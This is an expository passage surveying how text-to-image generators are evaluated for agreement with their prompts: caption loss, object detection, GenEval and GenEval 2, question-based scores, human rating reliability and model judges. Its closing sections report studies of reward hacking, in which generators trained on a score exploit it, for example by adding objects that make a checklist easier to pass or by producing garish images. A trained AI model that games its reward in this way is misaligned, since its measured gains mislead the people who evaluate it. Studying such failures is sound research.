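The caption loss that Ding and colleagues proposed with CogView doesn't require a new description, because it only measures how predictable the original caption is from the image. The loss is still higher when other words would fit the image too. If "cup" and "mug" fit a picture equally well and the model divides its probability between them, "cup" gets at most 0.5, which adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the loss for that word. But this penalty is similar for every clear picture of a cup, so it largely cancels when we compare generators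 on the same captions.

A bigger weakness is that the loss averages over all the words. Suppose each of the ten words in our caption is one token, and moving the apples to the wrong side lowers the probability of "left" from 0.5 to 0.05. The caption loss then rises by $(\ln 10)/10$, or 0.23, which is about half the gap between CogView and DM-GAN. If the model doesn't distinguish left from right, the probability wouldn't fall at all.

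Ding and colleagues also used the caption loss to choose the best of several candidate images, and compared this with using CLIP to choose. The caption loss led to a better FID and CLIP to a higher Inception score. Since neither score takes the caption into account, the comparison doesn't show which method chose images that better matched their captions.

### Looking for the objects

Semantic Object Accuracy (SOA) relies on an object detector, a program that draws labelled boxes around objects in a picture. Hinz and colleagues searched the MS-COCO captions for words that imply one of the 80 kinds of object that their detector, YOLOv3, recognises. This takes some care, because the words "hot dog" in a caption don't imply that the image should show a dog. They then generated three images for most of these captions and checked whether the detector found the object.

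Say there are $K$ kinds of object. For kind $k$, there are $n_k$ images whose caption names it, and the detector finds it in $h_k$ of them. Then

$$\text{SOA-C} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{h_k}{n_k}, \qquad \text{SOA-I} = \frac{h_1 + \dots + h_K}{n_1 + \dots + n_K}$$

SOA-C weights every kind of object equally, while SOA-I weights every image equally, so common objects such as people count for more in SOA-I.

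Our caption contributes one image to "apple" and one to "cup". An image of a single green apple to the right of a red cup would pass the checks for both objects. SOA doesn't penalise extra objects either, because captions rarely mention everything in a scene.

Even so, SOA separates photographs from generated images much better than the Inception score or R-precision did at the time. Real MS-COCO photographs score 75.0% on SOA-C, and the best generator in the comparison, OP-GAN, scores 35.9%. The difference is largest for rare objects. On the 40 least common kinds of object, photographs score 71.2% and DM-GAN scores 19.2%, compared with 78.8% and 47.7% on the 40 most common.

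A detector can find an object that a person would not recognise. Hinz and colleagues noticed that generators did especially well on zebras, giraffes and pizzas, which have distinctive surfaces. Many of the generated zebras were shapeless blobs with black and white stripes, but the detector still detected them as zebras because it responds more to texture than to shape. They therefore warn that a detection rate of 80% does not necessarily mean that 80% of the objects are drawn well.

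A generator can also learn to score well with a particular detector. CP-GAN, which trains with the detector that SOA uses, scored higher than real photographs. *TISE* repeated the test with a different detector, Mask R-CNN, and the photographs scored highest at 90.0%, compared with 81.9% for CP-GAN. CP-GAN was still 14 points ahead of the next generator, AttnGAN++, though people had rated the images from AttnGAN++ slightly higher. Perhaps CP-GAN's objects are easier to identify than those of other generators, but both detectors may also classify the same flawed textures as objects.

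### Checking number, colour and position

*TISE* adds a test for numbers. A program counts the objects in images generated from 1,000 captions that mention a count. The error for an image is the root mean square of the differences between the caption's numbers and the program's counts. If an image for our caption has three apples and one cup, the error is $\sqrt{(1^2 + 0^2)/2} \approx 0.71$. Real photographs have an average error of 1.05, and the best generator has 1.57. The error for photographs should be close to zero, so much of the measured error must come from mistakes by the counting program or captions that don't count everything.

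Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, check colour and position as well. Applied to our caption, their checks would go like this:

1. **Objects.** A detector trained on MS-COCO draws a box around each apple and cup and traces their outlines.
2. **Number.** There must be exactly two apples. The detector tends to report too many objects of the same kind, so for this check only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.9 count, instead of the usual 0.3.
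3. **Colour.** The program cuts out each object and paints its background grey. CLIP then chooses between texts such as "a photo of a red apple" and "a photo of a green apple".
4. **Position.** The centre of each apple's box must lie far enough to the left of the centre of the cup's box.

The image counts as correct only if it passes every check. GenEval's 553 prompts are simpler than our caption and fall into six groups: one object, two objects, a given number of objects, a coloured object, two objects in a given relative position, and two objects with different colours. The overall score is the average of the six groups' success rates.

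The colour check uses CLIP, which often attaches an adjective to the wrong object. Cutting out the objects removes most of this problem, because CLIP then processes only one object at a time. Ghosh and colleagues measured how well the colour check agreed with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For images with two coloured objects, agreement was 0.01 with the whole image and 0.49 with the objects cut out. Agreement between two people was 0.65.

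To test the complete method, the researchers collected five judgements on each of 1,200 images. GenEval's results matched people's judgements 83% of the time and CLIPScore's 80%, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. GenEval's lead is small, but the researchers favoured CLIPScore by choosing the pass mark that suited it best for each group of prompts. GenEval was 22 points better on numbers but slightly worse on single objects and single colours, where nearly every method does well.

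In the 2023 tests, the best generator, IF-XL, scored 61% overall. It drew single objects correctly 97% of the time, but it drew two objects with the right colours only 35% of the time and in the right positions only 13% of the time. When IF-XL drew both objects, it tended to put the one mentioned first on the left. Our caption would therefore make it seem better at positioning objects than it is, so a fair test also needs captions with "to the right of".

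The checks fail in predictable ways. If an object has holes, the background shows through and can make the colour check give the wrong answer. The detector may put overlapping apples in one box and miscount them. It also recognises only 80 kinds of object, so GenEval can count people but not fingers.

### Asking questions about the image

A vision-language model that answers questions isn't limited to a fixed list of objects. Hu and colleagues use one in TIFA, which works as follows:

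1. A language model, GPT-3, splits the caption into elements and writes two questions for each. For "two", these might be "are there two apples?" and "how many apples are there?", with the choices 1 to 4.
2. A second language model answers the same questions from the caption alone, and the program discards any question on which the two disagree. When people checked 1,000 of the remaining questions, they found only 7 unreasonable.
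3. A vision-language model answers the questions from the image.
4. The score is the share of correct answers:

$$\mathrm{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

Here $a_i$ is the answer that follows from the caption, $\hat a_i$ is the answer from the image, and the term in the sum is 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise.

With one yes-or-no question for each of the six elements, and programs that never make a mistake, we can compare the methods on five images:

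| What the image shows | SOA: objects found | GenEval's checks | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| what the caption says | 2 of 2 | pass | 6 of 6 |
| three apples | 2 of 2 | fail | 5 of 6 |
| blue apples and a red cup | 2 of 2 | fail | 4 of 6 |
| the apples on the right | 2 of 2 | fail | 5 of 6 |
| no cup | 1 of 2 | fail | 3 of 6 |

The questions allow partial credit and identify the error. They would work equally well for a caption about fog or a birthday party, which GenEval has no check for.

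TIFA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with people's ratings of the 800 images, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore and 0.34 for the best formula that compares captions. The rating instructions may have raised TIFA's correlation a little, because raters were instructed to consider how many elements of the text were missing or wrong, which is close to what TIFA counts.

The result depends on the model that answers the questions. The correlation was 0.49 when Hu and colleagues used the weakest of the five models they tried. The best one, mPLUG, gave the same answer as people 84.5% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, it would answer all six questions about our caption correctly only 36% of the time. This is much less of a problem for comparing generators than for judging a single picture, because a comparison averages over thousands of images.

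Treating the questions separately can also give an image credit for something it doesn't show. Suppose the image shows two red apples next to a blue plate, with no cup. If we ask a model "is the cup blue?", it may well say yes, and the image gets a point for the missing cup's colour. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023) uses a graph to record which questions depend on others. The question about the cup's colour depends on whether there is a cup, and the question about position depends on whether both objects are present. If the answer to the first question is no, the method skips the ones that depend on it. Hu and colleagues had given their human raters much the same rule, that if an object is missing, its attributes count as missing too, but TIFA's formula doesn't include it.

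### One question or many?

VQAScore, from 2024, does without separate questions. It puts the whole caption into one question and takes the probability that the model gives to the answer "yes":

$$\mathrm{VQAScore} = P(\text{"yes"} \mid \text{image, "Does this image show two red apples to the left of a blue cup?"})$$

No language model has to write questions, so none can leave out part of the caption. The probability also reflects some of the model's uncertainty, since a less certain yes gets a lower score. However, we can't tell from a low score whether the number, the colour or the position is wrong.

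Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, combine the two ideas in a method called Soft-TIFA. It asks one question for each element, as TIFA does, but uses the probability of the correct answer. There are two ways to average these probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$:

$$\mathrm{AM} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k, \qquad \mathrm{GM} = \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big)^{1/K}$$

The arithmetic mean estimates how many elements are right. The geometric mean falls sharply if a single element is wrong, so Kamath and colleagues use it to estimate whether the whole image is right.

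Suppose the apples are on the wrong side, and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 for five elements and 0.05 for the position. The arithmetic mean is 0.80 and the geometric mean is 0.58. The geometric mean is closer to 0, which would mean "wrong", but still far from it. An average geometric mean of 45% therefore doesn't mean that 45% of the images are correct. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026), which presents a system that repeatedly edits its own images, warns that the score isn't the share of requirements met either.

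Kamath and colleagues tested the methods on 800 new prompts. The prompts follow a template that our caption would fit, with up to three kinds of object and between three and ten elements. People judged images that eight generators made for half of the prompts, and an image counted as correct only if every element was right. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a correct image gets a higher score than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. For the last column, a language model expanded the prompts before generation, but the evaluation still used the original text.

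| Method | All prompts | Original prompts | Expanded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 94.5% | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 93.0% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| VQAScore | 92.4% | 93.5% | 90.5% |
| TIFA | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

All the methods do well, and the differences are small. VQAScore does better than TIFA on the original prompts and worse on the expanded ones. The comparison doesn't include *Davidsonian Scene Graph*.

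Values above 90% are also less impressive than they sound. The test compares images for different prompts, and an image is much less likely to be entirely correct if its prompt has ten elements than if it has three. If a generator gets each element right 85% of the time, independently of the others, a score based only on the length of the prompt would reach about 67%. Telling a better image from a worse one for the same caption is harder, and these figures don't measure how well the methods do that.

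### Why GenEval no longer separates the best generators

Researchers have used GenEval as a main test for many well-known generators, often to report gains of two or three points. Kamath and colleagues checked whether its results still match people's judgements. They collected more than 23,000 judgements on images from eight generators, with three people judging each image. The table shows seven of the generators, all without expanded prompts. The last two columns show people's judgements for the new prompts in GenEval 2.

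| Generator | GenEval, automatic | GenEval, people | GenEval 2: elements right | GenEval 2: whole prompt right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | 33.7% | 2.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | 45.3% | 4.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 69.6% | 77.0% | 67.8% | 14.3% |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 15.3% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | 71.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | 82.0% | 26.8% |
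| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | 84.4% | 31.0% |

For the two oldest generators, GenEval's score is within about three points of people's judgement. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it is almost 18 points too low. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, because the generators changed while the detector and the version of CLIP that grade them stayed the same. The drift also affects the ranking, with GenEval placing Gemini third when people place it first.

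One cause is that the position check uses flat boxes. If a suitcase is under a table, their boxes overlap a lot, and GenEval is likely to reject a correct picture. The same could happen to our apples if the generator draws them from an unusual angle, partly in front of the cup.

*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for controlling generators, adds some evidence from newer images. Of the 227 images that GenEval had marked as wrong, GPT-5.5 marked 190 (84%) as correct. GPT-5.5 may have accepted some incorrect images, and the check didn't cover images that GenEval had accepted. But the result fits the human judgements. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), which presents a training method for generators, also warns that detector errors can make GenEval reject correct images.

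Better detectors alone may not solve the problem. *SANEval* (2026) replaces the fixed list of objects with a detector that can search for any named object. Its scores correlate with people's ratings at 0.22, compared with −0.03 for GenEval and −0.02 for T2I-CompBench++, another collection of automatic tests, on the same images. An audit found that 96.6% of the boxes from SANEval's detector were correct, so wrong boxes can't explain the low correlation. Objects that the detector missed might, since an audit of the boxes wouldn't find them.

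Even with a perfect grader, GenEval couldn't usefully compare the newest generators in the table. With expanded prompts, people judged between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from the last four generators to be correct, which leaves hardly any room for their scores to differ.

GenEval 2 leaves much more room for improvement. In the best result, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts got 85.3% of elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. Most of that gap arises because a whole prompt counts as right only if every element is right. If each element had a 0.853 probability of being right, independently of the others, then 62% of prompts with three elements would be entirely right, and 20% of those with ten. The average over all lengths would be 38%, close to what people found. Most of the errors are in counting, positions and actions such as "chasing", while the objects themselves are nearly always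 there. Qwen-Image got 99% of the objects right and 60% of the positions.

*EPIC* and *Look Back to Move Forward* already use GenEval 2 as their main test. They report its automatic score, which is higher than the score from people judging whole prompts. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the automatic score (a geometric mean) is 44.6% and the human score is 31.0%. The automatic score also puts Stable Diffusion 3.5 slightly ahead of Flux.1-dev, whereas people ranked Flux.1-dev higher, though the two were only a point apart.

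### Harder prompts for current generators

By October 2026, recent generators were scoring about 90% on GenEval, and scores on some newer tests were climbing too. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that GPT-Image-2 gets 74.6% on GenExam, which covers school and university subjects, and that Nano Banana Pro gets 53.7% on MathGen, which covers mathematical drawings. In response, the paper introduces 801 prompts meant to be as hard as possible while leaving no doubt about what counts as correct. One prompt describes 23 dice that add up to 131, and another describes a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun.

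The grading combines questions with detection. A vision-language model first answers easy questions, such as whether the picture shows many dice. If any answer is no, the image scores 0. For most of the hard requirements, the program has boxes or lines drawn on the image, such as one box around each die. It uses the model to check whether they are in the right place and tries again if they aren't. An ordinary script, rather than the model, then counts the boxes and adds up the numbers.

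The strict score is the percentage of images that meet every requirement, and the relaxed score gives partial credit.

| System | Strict score | Relaxed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code that draws the image | 40.5 | 56.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.0 | 48.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
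| GPT-Image-2 | 10.2 | 23.4 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5 | 10.3 |

These scores distinguish between systems that GenEval can't. But the researchers picked the prompts for their difficulty, so the scores don't mean that Nano Banana Pro gets three out of four captions wrong in ordinary use.

Low scores here also have more than one cause. Rewriting the prompts more than doubled the strict score of GPT-Image-2.5, although the image generator stayed the same. The largest gain was on prompts that require a calculation first, where the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8. In those cases the generator could draw the right image once another model had worked out what the image should contain. On spatial tasks, the strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5 with rewritten prompts.

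GPT-6 Astra, a language model that drew each image by writing a web page, did best, even though its pictures were less attractive. A program can place exactly 35 objects by repeating an instruction 35 times. These plain pictures agreed closely with their text, unlike the sharp picture of a yellow bird for a caption about a red one.

The grading may favour weaker generators. If the program can't place its boxes and lines after several attempts, it removes the task from that system's results instead of counting it as a failure. This can happen because the objects are tiny, overlap confusingly or aren't what the prompt asked for. Each system's score therefore covers a slightly different set of prompts, and some of the removed tasks were probably failures.

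## How far can current measures of agreement be trusted?

Measures that compare an image with its caption can be wrong too, so researchers test them. They check whether the scores correlate with people's ratings, whether images with more errors score lower, whether repeating the measurement gives the same result, and whether a generator trained to raise the score actually improves. A measure can pass some of these tests and fail others.

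### Following people's ratings

The most common test of a measure is to correlate its scores with human ratings. Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) collected about a million human judgements for this purpose in *EvalMuse-40K*. They took 2,000 prompts from real users and had GPT-4 write 2,000 more to test skills such as counting and placing objects. Twenty generators produced 40,000 images from these prompts. Three people rated how well each image matched its prompt, from 1 to 5, and marked which elements of the prompt it showed. If their ratings were two or more points apart, the researchers collected three more ratings.

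The table shows rank correlations with the ratings for a quarter of these images and for three older collections. HPSv2, PickScore and ImageReward are preference scores from models trained to predict which image people will like better. FGA-BLIP2 is the researchers' own model, trained on the ratings for the other three quarters of the images.

| Measure | EvalMuse-40K | GenAI-Bench | TIFA's images | RichHF |
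|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| HPSv2 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| PickScore | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| ImageReward | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| VQAScore | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| FGA-BLIP2 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

FGA-BLIP2 leads VQAScore by 0.29 on its own collection but by less than 0.07 on the others. The test prompts in its own collection weren't in its training data, but the images came from the same generators as the training images and the ratings from the same project, so much of its lead probably doesn't carry over to other data.

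People don't simply count elements when they rate an image, so their own marks for the elements, averaged for each image, correlate with their overall ratings at only 0.73. A question-based metric that answered every question exactly as people do would also reach 0.73 here. TIFA reached 0.43 at best, so most of its shortfall comes from wrong answers or poor questions.

A comparison across prompts can also give a measure a higher correlation because it separates easy prompts from hard ones, as in the test of methods for GenEval 2. Suppose people give two images for an easy prompt 5 and 4, and two images for a hard prompt 2 and 1. A measure that scores the same images 4, 5, 1 and 2 gives the worse image the higher score for both prompts, yet its rank correlation with people's scores is 0.6, higher than most of the values in the table.

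### Images with known errors

Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, avoid this problem by comparing only images for the same prompt. Their test, T2IScoreScore, has 165 prompts with 4 to 76 images each, grouped by their errors. If the prompt asks for a boy in a green shirt with fruit, an image with a blue shirt has one error, and an image with a blue shirt and no fruit has two. The test never compares an image that has only the wrong shirt with one that only lacks the fruit, since people could reasonably disagree about which is worse.

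The ordering score is the rank correlation between the number of errors and the measure's scores, arranged so that 100 is best. The separation score uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

$$D = \max_s |F_1(s) - F_2(s)|$$

where $F_1(s)$ and $F_2(s)$ are the shares of images in two neighbouring groups that score at most $s$. It is 100% if the two groups' scores don't overlap. In this table, "DSG" is the method from *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, and VIEScore asks a vision-language model for a rating. The middle column covers only errors that generators made by themselves, without the researchers planning them.

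| Measure | Ordering, all images | Ordering, generators' own errors | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 71.4 | 69.3 | 90.7 |
| TIFA with mPLUG | 71.0 | 68.2 | 80.6 |
| TIFA with GPT-4V | 77.9 | 69.5 | 83.2 |
| DSG with GPT-4V | 79.6 | 73.0 | 84.2 |
| VIEScore | 37.8 | 33.2 | 51.8 |

DSG with GPT-4V is less than four points ahead of CLIPScore on the generators' own errors, though it needs about a million times as much computation. Saxon and colleagues conclude that measures requiring less computation are sufficient or even preferable.

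The ordering scores support this conclusion better than the separation scores do. Separation is measured with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which ignores which group scores higher, and small groups can easily differ by chance. With three images in each group, random scores would produce an average separation of 57%. TIFA and DSG also give many images the same score, which lowers their separation. The vision-language models are from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The test also counts errors without weighting them by severity, so it can't show whether a measure treats a missing dog as worse than a slightly wrong colour.

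### Repeating the measurement

Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, argue that a measure should be robust and significant as well as agree with people. A measure is robust if its result holds when a generator starts from different random noise, or when someone changes an image too slightly for a person to notice. It is significant if a higher score reflects a meaningful advantage.

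The researchers tested VQAScore, CLIPScore and DSGScore, the DSG method's score. Four generators each drew one image per caption for 1,000 MS-COCO captions, using each of three random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting noise. Each cell gives the averages over the three seeds.

| Generator | VQAScore | CLIPScore | DSGScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 91.18, 90.90, 91.06 | 26.39, 26.34, 26.36 | 93.66, 91.99, 93.52 |
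| Stable Diffusion XL | 86.63, 86.01, 85.77 | 25.93, 25.81, 25.85 | 89.68, 90.04, 90.44 |
| PixArt-Sigma | 87.04, 87.16, 86.72 | 25.78, 25.71, 25.75 | 90.52, 90.53, 89.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 76.26, 75.79, 77.32 | 25.76, 25.58, 25.76 | 83.23, 82.64, 83.88 |

VQAScore ranks the models in the same order with every seed. With the third seed, CLIPScore reverses the order of PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and DSGScore reverses the order of Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-Sigma. Zhang and Wan therefore consider CLIPScore and DSGScore less trustworthy.

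They deny that narrow gaps alone explain the swaps. With the second seed, CLIPScore's gap was 0.13 for the pair that later swapped and only 0.10 for Stable Diffusion XL and PixArt-Sigma, which never swapped. But averaged over all three seeds, the gap is 0.05 for the pair that swapped and 0.12 for the pair that didn't, so narrow gaps do explain CLIPScore's swap. Any noisy measurement will sometimes reverse the order of two nearly equal generators. The disagreement between CLIPScore and VQAScore is more worrying. CLIPScore puts Stable Diffusion 1.5 almost level with PixArt-Sigma, while VQAScore puts it ten points behind, and more seeds can't settle which is right.

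A test of tiny changes raised every colour value in the images from Stable Diffusion 3 by 1, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Change in an image's score | VQAScore | CLIPScore | DSGScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| average | 0.44 | 0.74 | 3.09 |
| largest | 10.36 | 7.30 | 50.00 |

CLIPScore's average change is larger than the 0.63-point gap between the best and worst generators with the first seed. This is a serious fault when judging a single image. It matters less when comparing generators if the changes go up and down equally often, because over 1,000 images they would then shift the average by only about 0.03. Zhang and Wan report the size of the changes but not their direction, so we can't tell whether they cancel out.

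The study tested significance with a paired t-test, which checks whether chance could explain a difference in averages, and counted how often one generator's image outscored the other's. With the second seed, PixArt-Sigma's average VQAScore was significantly higher than Stable Diffusion XL's (87.16 against 86.01), yet Stable Diffusion XL had the higher-scoring image for 50% of captions and PixArt-Sigma for 49%. PixArt-Sigma's images must have scored higher by larger margins. Even Stable Diffusion 3, which averaged about 4.5 points more than Stable Diffusion XL, had the higher-scoring image only about 60% of the time.

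PixArt-Sigma and Stable Diffusion XL also differed significantly on CLIPScore, but in the opposite direction. A significance test can rule out chance but not a bias in the measure. Zhang and Wan didn't collect human ratings or propose a better measure, so their study doesn't show which of the two generators follows its captions better.

Some researchers now report how noisy their scores are. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) estimates that a GenEval 2 score from one image per prompt varies by about 1.3 points for one generator and 2.4 for another. Averaging four images per prompt roughly halves this variation.

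Other studies replace the model that does the grading. *Blending Concepts* (2026), which tests visual metaphors, found that two graders ranked the same five generators highest, in the same order. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) tests generators that work from several reference images. Its top three stayed the same when GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini 3 Pro as the grader, but three lower-ranked generators changed places. The paper concludes that graders hardly favour generators from their own company. However, the top three all come from Google and OpenAI, which also made the graders, and both graders used checklists written by Gemini.

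Agreement between graders can be much lower. In *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026), two graders' scores correlated at only 0.58 to 0.63 on 46 pairs of scientific figures. *JoLT* (2026) compared nine measures of text-image agreement, concluded that they measure substantially different things, and based its main claims on a study with people. Even perfect stability would be little evidence that a measure works, since a measure that gave every image the same score would also be perfectly stable.

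### Human ratings as the standard

*Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers and found that 17 had no human evaluation. Of the other 20, 18 gave the number of samples, but only four said how many people rated each one. None reported how well the raters agreed.

The researchers measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if raters always agree and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. With vague labels such as "matches just slightly", alpha for ratings of how well images matched their captions was 0.07. More specific labels, such as "has a few minor discrepancies", raised it to 0.26. Using only workers whom Mechanical Turk had certified as "Masters" raised it to 0.44.

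In a comparison of four generators, raters' agreement on caption match (alpha) was 0.48 on MS-COCO but only 0.19 on DrawBench, a set of prompts with long texts, rare words and misspellings. Raters may therefore agree least on difficult prompts, which researchers need to tell good generators apart.

Human ratings are more reliable when many are averaged. Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings for each of 13 photographs and 13 images from Stable Diffusion, then drew small random samples of these ratings. In some samples, the generated images appeared to match their captions better than the photographs did. The number of prompts also affects reliability. Otani and colleagues recommend more than 100 in one part of the paper and more than 500 in another, while many of the surveyed studies used fewer than 100.

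Some later studies are more careful. To recheck GenEval, Kamath and colleagues asked three people to judge each image, with separate questions about whether it matched the prompt and how good it looked. All three gave the same answer 85.1% of the time. For GenEval 2, they used only one rater per image, after a trial with 200 images in which three raters were unanimous 91% of the time. *DefaultShift* (2026) collected three judgements on each of 300 images and reports a Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, of 0.71 for colours and 0.64 for backgrounds.

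Small checks are still used, though. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) justifies its automatic grader with three people's ratings of 120 images. These few examples don't show how common either practice is.

### Vision-language models as judges

General vision-language models do best when they answer narrow questions. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with those of one person on 1,810 yes-or-no questions about 100 generated images. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer as the person 93.0% of the time, and Qwen3.5-27B 91.9%. The benchmark has about 30 questions per prompt, so a model with this accuracy would still give two or three wrong answers per image.

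Choosing the better of two results is harder. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 3 Pro picks the result people prefer 75% to 80% of the time, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro do so 66% to 75% of the time, compared with over 90% for people. These figures cover four tasks, including image editing. The supplement to *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) shows that accuracy on image generation depends heavily on the prompts. On prompts from WISE, a benchmark that requires world knowledge, judges scored between 47% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Generation Navigator* (2026), a judge that guides the generator agreed with people on about 70% of pairs, excluding those that either the judge or people called a tie.

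The errors are systematic. *UniGenBench++* (2025) examined 168 cases in which Gemini disagreed with the human consensus. In 53% of them, the question was about relations between things or how they were combined, which CLIP also handles badly. Judges can also favour an image because of its position in the pair, so *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows some pairs to its judge in both orders.

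Models trained specially for grading also have weaknesses. *DynEval* (2026) gives examples of the EvalMuse scorer failing on counting and on prompts that specify what should be absent. These examples were selected for a paper that proposes a rival scorer, so they show that such failures occur but not how often.

### What preference votes measure

Preference scores usually come from votes between two images for the same prompt. A model gives each image a number $r$ and learns to make

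$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

fit the votes. The votes don't record why people chose an image. Suppose voters simply add up an image's agreement and its attractiveness. For "a red bird with black wings", a plain but correct picture gets 2 + 0, and a beautiful yellow bird gets 0 + 3. The yellow bird then wins 73% of the votes. A model that predicts this is right about preference, but anyone who reads its score as agreement will pick the wrong bird.

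Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks generators by such votes. Ban and colleagues tested 11 of its systems on 310 demanding user prompts averaging about 430 words. Recraft V4 ranked 29th on the leaderboard but fourth of the 11 in the share of requirements met, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 ranked 15th on the leaderboard but tenth in the test. They conclude that a high rank does not predict faithfulness. This is too strong, because Arena scores and faithfulness in their table have a rank correlation of about 0.65. Some of the mismatch may also come from the prompts, since people vote on all kinds of prompts and the benchmark uses only hard ones.

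Stronger guidance also tends to raise preference scores. *Guidance Matters* (2026) used SDXL to generate images of an astronaut on a horse at four guidance strengths from 5.5 to 20. HPSv2 rose from 31.45 to 32.60, although the strongest settings damaged the picture. ImageReward and CLIPScore showed the same tendency over many prompts, but PickScore did not. Some of the rise may be deserved, because guidance does improve the match with the prompt. When the paper compared eight newer guidance methods with ordinary guidance of the same effective strength, their advantage shrank considerably. One of the eight was the paper's own method, designed to raise preference scores without improving the pictures.

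### Training a generator to raise the score

A measure that works on ordinary images may stop working once a generator is trained to raise it. Otani and colleagues found an average CLIPScore of 0.82 for images from LAFITE, a generator trained with CLIP, and 0.76 for real photographs. But people rated the photographs' match with their captions at 4.78 out of 5 and that of LAFITE's images at 3.73.

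In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro with different scores as the reward. Training on a preference score produced garish colours and, according to other measures, images that matched their prompts less well. Training on an object detector, or on a model that judges how well an image matches its prompt, produced simple scenes around a central object and lowered attractiveness scores. All the rewards led to deformed objects, such as duplicated limbs.

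The researchers compared 202 pairs of images in which one image had deformities and the other didn't. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and the model that judges how well an image matches its text did so in 149. A measure of agreement may reasonably ignore deformities, because a bent tennis racket still matches a description of a tennis racket. But training on agreement alone therefore does little to prevent them.

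Training raised the consistency score on WISE from 0.242 to between 0.291 and 0.321, depending on the reward, and realism rose too. Either the deformities were less common than the examples suggest, or the grading on WISE missed many of them.

Training an image generator on a preference score can reduce agreement between its images and their prompts. When Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the preference score HPSv3 alone, that score rose by 33%, but the share of requirements met fell by about 14%. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) also shows an image that violates its prompt despite a high HPSv3 score. Training another generator, FLUX.1-dev, on a checklist of requirements combined with PickScore raised faithfulness by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. Training and evaluation used the same kind of checklist, so part of the gain in faithfulness may come from exploiting weaknesses in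 the judge.

In their later paper, Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev and had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare its images with those of the original model. The model trained on the checklist alone won only 36.6% of comparisons, because its images had washed-out detail and lost requested styles. Adding a preference score helped, but the generator also began to insert objects that made the checklist easier to satisfy. For a prompt describing toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, it put a solid toy horse on the table.

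The researchers added questions about unwanted content and detectors for known tricks, such as garbled text. The final version won 66.0% of comparisons. It also gained 69 points in people's votes on Arena, enough to beat the original about 60% of the time. Because voters judge attractiveness as well as agreement, their votes don't show how much of the gain is due to agreement.

A second automatic measure doesn't always reveal that a generator is exploiting the measure it was trained on. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), PickScore, which was not used in training, stalled or fell as the generator began adding people that nobody had requested. But in *GDRO* (2026), a separate model's agreement score rose as the exploitation increased. In the same paper, 21 people compared images from generators trained to draw readable text, and they noticed that one method's images had become worse and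 matched their prompts less well.

### A faulty measurement and a missing one

The Inception score shares some faults with current measures of agreement. It depends on the classifier used, and small changes to the pixels can raise it to 900 or more. But a simple calculation shows that the Inception score doesn't measure agreement at all, while the current measures do so imperfectly.

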